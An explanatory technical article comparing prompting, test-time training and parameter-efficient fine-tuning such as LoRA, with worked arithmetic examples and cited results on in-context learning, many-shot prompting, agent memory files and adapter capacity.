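# Prompting, test-time training and parameter-efficient fine-tuning: what each changes in a deployed AI model, and when

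## What can change in a model that is already in use

A large language model produces text by running its input through a calculation that uses billions of numbers set during training. Because training is slow and expensive, a developer usually trains a model once and then serves it to many people. The model's behaviour can still change after that. Users and developers can change the text that the model receives before it answers (prompting). A system can run a few more training steps while it works on a particular case (test-time training, or TTT). A developer can also train a small extra set of numbers for some purpose and leave them in place (parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT).

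Prompting, test-time training and parameter-efficient fine-tuning can often do the same job. A law firm that wants contract summaries in its house format could paste two old summaries into the prompt, train a small add-on on a thousand of them, or have the model train briefly on each new contract before summarising it. These methods differ in what they change, when, for how long and for whom, but the usual terms tend to hide these differences. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, point out that "fine-tuning" may refer to updating every parameter, updating some layers while others stay fixed, or training an add-on.

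### The parts of a deployed language model

The *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns during training. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. In ordinary use the weights are *frozen*, which means the model uses them to compute an answer without changing them.

The *context* is all the text that the model reads before it answers. It includes the user's question, the conversation so far, any examples or retrieved documents, and usually a *system prompt*, the standing instructions from whoever operates the service. Context can supply facts that the weights lack. *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) contains the system prompt that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses for one of its smaller models. The version of November 9, 2026 gives January 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge, but it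 also describes models that Anthropic first released in June 2026. The weights contain no record of those releases, so the model gets this information from the context.

*Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way from context to answer. They depend on both the weights and the context, so they change with each new input. A fixed model can hold past information in its activations, or an update can write the same information into its weights. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes these two cases.

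Some activations are worth keeping for a while. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and to process each token a model needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token before it. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes how serving systems avoid computing these again and again. In a phase called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and saves the keys and values of its tokens at every layer. It then writes the answer one token at a time, using the saved lists and adding each new token's own. This store is the *key-value cache*, and it can be very large. Its size in bytes is

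2 × L × H × D × S × b

for L layers, H key-value heads (units that work in parallel within a layer), D numbers per head, S tokens and b bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values need separate space. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) works this out for a model built like Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number. A context of 128K tokens takes roughly 40 GiB, or about 320 KiB for each token.

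Serving systems once deleted the cache when a request ended. Many now keep it so that a later request that opens with the same text can skip part of the work. The model learns nothing from a retained cache, because the same text and weights would have produced the same keys and values anyway. If the weights change, the saved keys and values no longer match them, and the system has to recompute the cache.

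A deployed system can also include adapters and external stores. An *adapter* is a small set of added parameters, which the operator can store separately from the base weights or merge into them. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *External stores* hold material outside the model, such as document indexes, notes from earlier tasks and libraries of saved procedures. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) groups these stores with system prompts, tool definitions and controlling code as the "harness" around a model. A document in a store affects an answer only after software copies it into the context.

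### Loss and one gradient step

Changing a model's weights requires a measure of error, called the *loss*, which is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from a target. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller.

Take a model with a single weight w that multiplies its input. Let w = 2, let the input be 1 and let the target be 3. The model outputs 2. With half the squared error as the loss,

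L = ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5.

The *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight rises. Here it is (2 − 3) × 1 = −1, which means that a slightly larger w would give a smaller loss. A *gradient step* moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the gradient and on a chosen *learning rate*. With a rate of 0.1,

new w = 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 2.1.

The output is now 2.1 and the loss is 0.405. The output is still below the target, and a second step would raise w only to 2.19. The step also changes the outputs for inputs it didn't use. For an input of 10, the model used to return 20 and now returns 21, even if 20 was correct.

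A language model does the same thing with billions of weights. Its usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Because the targets are tokens in the text itself, a system can compute a loss on a new document without human labels.

Gradient steps use more memory than answering does, because the system has to store intermediate activations to compute the gradient. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ViT-Base, an image model, needs 832 MB to run and 5,165 MB to run while being adapted with a gradient method called Tent.

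### The methods in one notation

A model with weights θ, given context c and case x, produces answer y with probability p(y | c, x; θ). Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same notation in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* to point out that, if the architecture is fixed, past experience can influence a model's later behaviour through the context c or the weights θ.

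Prompting changes c to some other context c′ and leaves θ alone. The answer comes from p(y | c′, x; θ).

Test-time training computes new weights from the case in hand,

θ′ = θ − η∇L,

where η is the learning rate and ∇L collects the gradients for all the weights that the method updates. The answer comes from p(y | c, x; θ′). The system then either resets the weights to θ or keeps θ′ for the next case. Methods vary in how many steps they take and how much of θ they touch.

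Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of parameters φ on a prepared dataset before serving begins, while the model's original weights θ stay frozen. Every later answer comes from p(y | c, x; θ, φ).

In the one-weight model, the equivalent of prompting is to leave w at 2 and change the input to 1.5, which gives an output of 3. Test-time training changes w to 2.1 before the model answers, then either resets w to 2 or keeps the new value. PEFT rewrites the model as (w + φ) times the input, holds w at 2 and trains φ, which moves from 0 to 0.1 after one step. The updated models from test-time training and PEFT give identical outputs for the same input, but the PEFT change is easier to undo later. Removing φ restores the original model exactly, while undoing a change to w requires a record of the old value.

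| Method | What changes | When | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | What the operator stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting by a user | c | At each request | The request or conversation | That user | The conversation, if anything |
| Prompting by an operator (system prompt) | c | When the operator edits the prompt | Until the next edit | Everyone whose requests carry the prompt | A text file |
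| TTT with a reset | Some or all of θ, or a temporary adapter | While the system handles a case | One case | Whoever brought the case | The original weights |
| TTT with accumulating updates | Some or all of θ, or an adapter | Case after case, during use | Until someone rolls it back | Everyone whom that copy serves afterwards | The current weights, plus older copies if rollback is to be possible |
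| PEFT | φ, with θ frozen | In a training run before serving | Until the operator removes or replaces φ | Everyone whose requests use φ | φ, alone or merged into θ |

These methods come from separate lines of research. In 2018, Krause and colleagues published dynamic evaluation, in which a language model takes gradient steps on the text it is processing. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) begins its account of test-time training for language models with that work. Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training under that name in 2020, using image classifiers. In the same year, OpenAI's GPT-3 made prompting with a few worked examples widely known. LoRA was published as a conference paper in 2022. Another line of research covers models with *fast weights*, a part of the model that it updates as it processes its input, using a rule fixed in advance.

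### Which numbers change, and for how long

Chen and colleagues rank the methods used during deployment by how long their effects last. A revised answer disappears when the episode ends, test-time weight updates last for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. Much of the harness is text, so changes to text can outlast test-time changes to the weights.

System prompts are the clearest example of lasting text. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a record of the ones Anthropic publishes, noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that on September 2, 2026, the page for Claude Haiku 4.5 held the original prompt of October 15, 2025 and one update, of January 18, 2026. The update had by then been the latest published version for more than seven months. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a system prompt opens every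 conversation in the company's web, desktop and mobile apps, but updates to it do not apply to the API, the interface through which outside developers use the models. An edit can therefore change behaviour for every user of the apps without affecting developers' products.

MEMO, a method for image classifiers that Niu and colleagues cover, is at the other extreme. It makes several altered copies of one picture and adjusts all of the model's weights so that the model gives a confident and consistent answer across the copies. It commonly restores the original weights before the next picture, so the change usually lasts for only one query.

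The operator can sometimes choose how long a change lasts. Tent updates an image model batch by batch, and the update lasts unless the operator resets the weights afterwards. Adapters can also be temporary or lasting. PEFT normally trains one for long use. Temp-LoRA, which *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) describes, trains one on a single long context so that the system can discard the text. Mirtaheri and colleagues keep updating one adapter across a series of tasks.

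Afdideh and colleagues classify what changes separately from how long the change lasts. They treat a production system prompt as a persistent, version-controlled part of the system, and a user's prompt as something that clears after the request or session. They count test-time weight changes as transient only if the system actually rolls the weights back. If the rollback fails silently, a change meant for one case persists.

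### Adaptation and extra computation

A model can also give better answers when the system uses more computation for each one. The model may write out a longer chain of reasoning before answering, or generate several answers from which one is chosen. Neither method is adaptation in the sense used above, although the gain in accuracy can look the same to someone who sees only the final answers.

Niu and colleagues separate the two by asking two questions. The first, *update*, is whether the system changes its own state in response to feedback during use. The second, *compute*, is how much calculation it devotes to a case and how it organises that calculation. Drawing five answers instead of one changes only compute, because all five come from the same p(y | c, x; θ) and the next user gets the same model. The effect can still be large. If a model solves a certain problem in 30% of attempts,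 five independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 83% of the time. The system then needs a way to select a correct solution, such as a test suite, a scoring model or a majority vote, and a poor selector loses the advantage.

More computation also brings diminishing returns. Niu and colleagues cite work showing that accuracy first rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer, because early mistakes carried forward. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 configurations of such methods. The best gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 percentage points, and it took roughly 20 times the computation.

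A model that reasons at length adds tokens to its own context and cache. Niu and colleagues don't count these tokens, or any other temporary state generated while answering, as "learning". If the system saves a lesson from that reasoning to a memory file and uses it on the next task, they count that as an update. Their term is therefore broader than test-time training as defined here, because a system can update in their sense with all its weights frozen. In the notation above, saving and reusing the lesson changes c for later cases.

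Some systems combine extra sampling with training. Mirtaheri and colleagues have a model attempt each task 16 times in parallel, and one of their methods uses the differences in reward among those attempts to update the adapter. To avoid mistaking the benefit of extra attempts for learning, they score only the first round on each task, before the system has adapted to it, and use the average success rate of the 16 attempts instead of the best result.

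## Prompting: changing what the model reads while its weights stay fixed

Adding two worked examples to a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the examples can affect the answer only through the activations the model computes from them. When a model does a task better because of examples or other information in its context, this is called *in-context learning*. Anyone with a copy of the model can trace the arithmetic behind in-context learning, but researchers disagree about whether that arithmetic amounts to a kind of training.

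### How examples reach the answer

Take the prompt "cat → cats, box → boxes, dog →". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors layer by layer. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information passes between tokens only through *attention*. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. To update the final arrow, a head compares that arrow's query with the key of each token so far and converts the scores into weights:

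αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the head's output, Σ αᵢvᵢ, is a weighted average of the values. If the only two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are 1 and 0, the output is 0.88. Without the first token, it would be 0.

The model adds this output to the arrow's vector and passes the sum through a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. The next layer does the same with the revised vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the arrow's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The examples make "dogs" more likely.

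Some heads matter more than others. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally. *Function-vector heads* carry a compact representation of the task, such as "make it plural". Adding that representation to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the most influential of these heads attend most to the output half of each example ("cats" and "boxes" here).

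*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The study disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average. Disabling function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed intact. Earlier studies had credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because some heads do both jobs. They had also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a different ability from learning a task from examples in the prompt.

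### Context as a temporary weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a change to the MLP's weights could reproduce the effect of the context on a given token. Let a(x) be the vector that attention passes to the MLP for token x without the context, a(C,x) the vector with context C, and W the MLP's first weight matrix. Then

W·a(C,x) = (W + ΔW)·a(x), where ΔW = W(a(C,x) − a(x))a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖².

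Multiplying ΔW by a(x) confirms this. The product a(x)ᵀa(x) equals ‖a(x)‖² and cancels the denominator, which leaves W(a(C,x) − a(x)), exactly the difference the context made. The formula requires only that a(x) is not zero.

For example, suppose W is the identity matrix, a(x) = (1, 0) and a(C,x) = (1, 0.5). The context adds (0, 0.5), and ‖a(x)‖² is 1, so ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), and W + ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Multiplying W + ΔW by (1, 0) gives (1, 0.5), the same result that W gives with the context.

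This ΔW works for only one token. Suppose another token has a(x′) = (0, 1), which the context would change to (0.2, 1). The patched matrix still returns (0, 1), as if there were no context, so that token needs its own patch, with rows (0, 0.2) and (0, 0).

Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the hardware never computes it. Computing it would still require running the model with the context first, to get the a(C,x) in the formula. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs used in current models such as Gemma and Llama. When they removed the prompt from Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights and patched the weights instead, the output probabilities were almost identical to those with the prompt. They had to recompute the patches for every token, and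 they note that infinitely many other patches would have worked too.

A single reusable patch can only approximate the context. Dherin and colleagues fitted one to as many as 100 sample queries in a one-layer model trained on linear regression. The patch's error on new queries shrank as they used more samples.

### Whether the model runs gradient descent

The equivalent patch changes with each token of context the model reads, and Dherin and colleagues show how to write each change as a gradient step. They also point out that this follows from algebra alone, because any sequence of changes fits the form if one picks a suitable loss for each step afterwards. For example, in the one-weight model with w = 2 and a target of 3, moving w to 1.7 takes the output further from the target, yet the move is a gradient step on the loss 3w with a learning rate of 0.1.

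The identity also holds for every prompt and any weights, including a model's random weights before training, so it can't show that a model is learning the task in its prompt. Showing this would require a loss that measures error on the task, and evidence that the model's computation follows the gradient of that loss.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, had offered such evidence for a simplified model. They left out the step that makes attention weights sum to 1, so that a head's output becomes Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). Now take a linear model whose weight starts at zero and give it one gradient step on the squared error over N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Its prediction for a new input x is

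(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

This is the same formula as the head's output, with the example inputs as keys, their answers as values and the new input as the query. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new input of 3 and η = 0.4, the formula gives 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 6, which is correct for a rule that doubles its input. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention-only models on random regression problems, the models either learned weights that matched this construction or made predictions very similar to those it gives. The researchers expected the result to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

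Dai and colleagues (2023) went further, describing in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) replied that showing some transformer *can* simulate gradient descent doesn't show that pretrained language models do. The small models had trained only on sequences of regression examples, while language models train on ordinary text. The construction also requires query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse.

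Their other argument is that the order of the examples in a prompt affects a language model's answer, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Shuffling the examples in a batch doesn't change a gradient step, which adds up their contributions, as the sum above shows. This argument doesn't rule out gradient descent that takes one example at a time, but Shen and colleagues also compared prompting and gradient descent directly on LLaMA-7B and found that they changed the model's outputs differently.

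Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, reached a similar result by measuring how each method moves a model's internal vectors. LoRA moved them in nearly the same direction for every input. The movement caused by examples in the prompt depended more on the input, and the part common to all inputs was nearly at right angles to LoRA's. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the analogy to prompts that contain earlier answers with scores, but their correspondence with reinforcement learning is exact only under simplifying conditions. Gradient descent is a good account of how some small models trained on regression learn from examples in the prompt, but for pretrained language models it remains a hypothesis with substantial evidence against it.

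The model may not need to learn anything new from the examples. Min and colleagues (2022), cited in a review of this debate by Dherin and colleagues, replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and saw little loss of accuracy. This suggests the examples mostly help a model pick out a task it already learned in training. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models start to follow switched labels, so how a model uses the examples may depend on its size.

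### How many examples help

Models with long contexts can read thousands of examples at once, a practice known as *many-shot prompting*. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, tested it on two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their main task was Banking77, in which a model sorts customers' banking questions into 77 categories.

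The smaller model's accuracy rose steadily and levelled off at about 50 to 70 examples per category. In one comparison with randomly chosen examples, it scored 80.8% with 3,850 examples and 82.3% with 5,390. The larger model did better with few examples, but its lead shrank as the prompt grew, and its accuracy fell with the longest prompt. Shuffling the same examples into ten different orders changed the smaller model's accuracy by 2–3%.

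The choice of examples mattered more than their order. When Upasani and colleagues gave the smaller model the single most similar example from each category, 77 in all, it scored 83.4%, slightly better than with the 5,390 random examples. With the 70 most similar examples from each category, the score dropped to 67.4%. Random selection across the whole dataset worked better in long prompts, probably because similar examples repeat one another.

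The larger model's results on other tasks show how much the benefit varies:

| Task | Baseline | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (extracting information from documents) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| SWDE (extracting data from websites) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
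| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| English to German translation | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

Scores are percentages of exact matches, except for F1 on DROP and BLEU on translation. The four examples probably raised the ARC-Challenge score by showing the model what form the answer should take, since the jump is too large for them to have taught it science. GPQA requires knowledge and reasoning that examples can't easily supply, and the small early gain there had mostly disappeared by 32 examples. The detailed findings on order and selection come from Banking77 alone, so they may not apply to other tasks.

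### Text that persists

A memory file, like a system prompt, lasts because software inserts it into new contexts, but it usually serves a single user or project. The saved material can also be a *soft prompt*, which consists of trained vectors instead of words. Training those vectors is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

Programmers now commonly give coding agents instructions in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and more than 60,000 public software projects have one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 smaller ones whose developers had written such files.

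Files that the agents generated themselves lowered success by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the smaller ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences from having no file was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The agents followed the instructions well, so they explored and tested more, which raised costs by over 20% on average. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. Another study of Codex agents found that the files saved time and tokens, but *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that the study did not control for how the text entered the context.

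An agent can also keep editing its own prompt as it works. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a system in which a model maintains a "playbook" of lessons. The model attempts a task, reviews what worked and what failed, and writes the lessons as short entries. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook, and each entry carries counts of how often it helped or harmed.

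The piecemeal editing is meant to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call *context collapse*. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, the model rewrites all its notes at each step. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average score on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, from 42.4% to 59.4%. GEPA, a prompt optimiser that has beaten reinforcement learning in some settings, reached 46.4%. On two financial tasks, ACE raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 81.9%. These gains depended on good feedback. When ACE learned during the test without access to correct answers, accuracy on one of the financial tasks fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

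Later tests were less favourable, though they came from researchers proposing rival methods. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, tried ACE on five tasks. ACE beat the base model on all five when it could train beforehand. On diagnosing diseases from symptoms, however, it scored 79.2%, while putting the training examples in the prompt scored 84.4%. When ACE learned during that test, it fell just below the base model. Playbooks also did not always transfer between models, and one written with DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 0.24 to 0.19 on predicting criminal charges.

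Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) compared several such methods on the same models in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the plain agent scored 64.6%, ACE 66.9% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 70.7%. On a shopping benchmark, however, Dynamic Cheatsheet cut the agent's score from 0.43 to 0.14. Their method keeps a rewrite only if it improves results on tasks the model did not use to write it. Without that check, the agent got all its practice tasks right and then scored 33 points lower on the test.

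### Limits

Every context has a maximum length. Upasani and colleagues stopped at 5,390 examples because the prompt had filled the models' 128K-token limit. The levelling-off they saw was close to that limit, and they could not measure beyond it. Long-running agents reach such limits as their history accumulates, so software has to decide what to keep. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compared three ways of doing this for an agent that repeatedly tries to improve a solution. After the first tenth of a run, a method called folding produced a new best result in 12.0% of attempts, against 10.2% for the baseline and 9.7% for another method, compaction. Folding also used fewer tokens than the baseline while covering more past attempts. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a way to automate such choices, which had mixed results on held-out tasks.

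The model has to process the added text on every call, although caching removes much of the repeated work. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE through OpenAI's API, the cache supplied 91.8% of input tokens and cut the input bill by 82.6%. Caching helps much less when the examples are chosen afresh for each question. Cached text also takes up memory. Ye and colleagues measured one playbook at 79,000 tokens, which would take up about 24 GiB when cached for a model like Llama-3.1-70B.

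Small differences in text can have large effects. Upasani and colleagues kept their template fixed and found 2–3% variation from order alone, which excludes any effect of rewording. In the ALFWorld tests, Nguyen and colleagues attribute a rise in success from 6.7% to 26.7% on one type of task largely to a one-line instruction in the agent's notes to use the desk lamp before examining objects. With the same notes, success on cleaning tasks fell by 6.5 points.

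Information in the context can also fail to affect the answer. In the Banking77 test, accuracy was 83.4% with the 77 most similar examples in the prompt, but fell to 67.4% when more than 5,000 others were added to them. One plausible cause is that attention weights must sum to 1. If one token scores 4 points higher than all the others, it gets 42% of a head's attention among 77 tokens but only 1% among 5,390. Trained models can partly compensate with larger score differences, but extra text still often adds little. For example, the playbook that grew to 79,000 tokens was just as accurate when it had 12,000.

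## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning: a small change that persists

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) stores an adaptation in trained parameters instead of text, so software doesn't have to send it with every request. PEFT methods differ mainly in where they put these parameters.

### What to train

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small new layers into BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Such a layer takes a token's vector h, shrinks it with a trained matrix D, applies a simple nonlinear function f, expands the result with a second trained matrix U, and adds it to the original vector:

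h → h + U·f(D·h)

The new layers start out returning their input, h, almost unchanged. *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) says this keeps training from failing. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, the method came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. It added only 3.6% more parameters per task.

The extra adapter layers slow the model down because the hardware has to compute them in sequence with the original layers. The *LoRA* paper (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured this slowdown on a medium-sized GPT-2 model. Single short inputs took 21% or 30% longer, depending on the adapter design, while large batches of longer inputs took 2–3% longer.

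The trained vectors of a soft prompt go at the start of the input, where the vectors for words would normally be. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Foundation Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five such vectors, which contain 20,480 trained numbers in total. *Prefix tuning* is similar, but supplies trained keys and values to the attention layers throughout the model. Both methods use up positions that could have held text. Hu and colleagues also found that prefix tuning was hard to train and that adding parameters sometimes made its results worse.

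The smallest methods train vectors that are already in the model or are easy to add. Many layers add a fixed vector, the *bias*, to their output, and BitFit trains only these biases. Other methods train a vector that multiplies the output number by number. If a layer returns (2, 3), adding a bias of (0, 1) gives (2, 4), and multiplying by a scaling vector of (1, 0.5) gives (2, 1.5). Neither changes how the layer combines its inputs, so these methods are less flexible than LoRA. In results that Hu and colleagues compiled for RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, BitFit averaged 85.2 on the GLUE benchmark, full fine-tuning 86.4 and LoRA 87.2.

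### How LoRA works

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The *rank* r is usually far smaller than d and k, which is why A and B are thin. The constant α sets the strength of the adapter.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. Gradient steps change A and B while W stays frozen. The first step changes only B, because A has no effect on the output while B is zero.

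For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, with r = 1, α = 1 and A = (1, 2). Suppose training changes the column B from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and leaves A unchanged. For the input (1, 1), W gives (1, 1). The adapter multiplies the input by A to get 3, then multiplies B by 3 to get (1.5, 0). Adding the two outputs gives (2.5, 1). The operator can also *merge* the adapter by adding BA to W in advance. The merged matrix has the rows (1.5, 1) and (0, 1), and it gives (2.5, 1) in a single multiplication.

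The savings are large for matrices of realistic size. A 4096×4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original count.

Training takes less memory because the system doesn't have to store gradients and related data for the frozen weights. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saving in computation is smaller. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, counts the multiplications per token for an N×N matrix. Full fine-tuning needs about 3N²: N² to compute the output, N² to pass gradients back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA avoids only the last N² and adds 6Nr for its own rank-r matrices. With N = 4096 and r = 16, it needs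 about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

### Few trained numbers can have large effects

LoRA can change every entry of W while training only 0.78% as many numbers, because the product BA has the same dimensions as W. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not its magnitude. In the 2×2 example, a B of (50, 0) would give an output of (151, 1) with the same number of trained parameters. The model also applies the change to every token, and later layers build on the result.

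Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this to an extreme. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses a few trained numbers to mix fixed random matrices, and can share those numbers across layers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems it attempts. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), the model averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests. It averaged 40.3% before this training and 55.2% with full fine-tuning, although Morris and colleagues took those two figures from another team's paper. The gain on GSM8K, one of the six tests, is unclear because they give the score before training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.

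Thirteen numbers can't store much mathematics, so the model probably already had most of the ability, and training made it use that ability more often. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during their original training. A small adapter can likewise bring out behaviour that nobody intended.

Larger adapters can hold a lot of new information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured their capacity by training them on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, so a sequence contained 704 bits of information, with no pattern to help a model predict it. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Capacity depended heavily on where the trained parameters were. With about 37,000 trained parameters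 each, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, one on the attention layers stored 2.03, and a soft prompt stored 0.19.

A rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-8B has 43.6 million parameters. If each parameter stores two bits, the adapter could hold about 11 megabytes, the size of more than a dozen novels in plain text. How much training data it retains depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in training data for an arithmetic task. With supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers, the model stored 92% of the information in the secrets. With reinforcement learning, it stored none, because it rarely or never guessed a secret and so was not rewarded for it.

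### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In the original experiments, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, but on tasks that became easy for later models. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and searching for the best learning rate for each method.

LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning when trained on up to 20 billion tokens of code. The best adapter solved 22.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, about as many as full fine-tuning solved after a fifth of the data. Full fine-tuning eventually reached 26.3%. With a smaller set of programming questions and answers, LoRA's score depended on its rank. After four passes through the data, it was 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. The best score for full fine-tuning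 was 49.7%.

Thinking Machines Lab attributed the difference to capacity. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate for each. On datasets of typical fine-tuning size, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank.

A rough calculation shows why 20 billion tokens were too many. The company estimates that language datasets contain about one bit of information per token, so 20 billion tokens contain about 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 0.7 billion parameters and, at two bits per parameter, could store about 1.4 billion bits. This comparison overstates the problem, since a model can learn from a dataset without memorising it, but the gap is large. Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity because the model learns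 only whether each answer was right, which is about one bit per attempt. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for the same model. In the company's reinforcement learning tests, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning.

The company also found that LoRA had to cover the MLP layers, because adapters on the attention layers alone did worse even with the same number of parameters. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and LoRA tolerated large batches less well. Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in these results, because it announced a LoRA training service in the same week.

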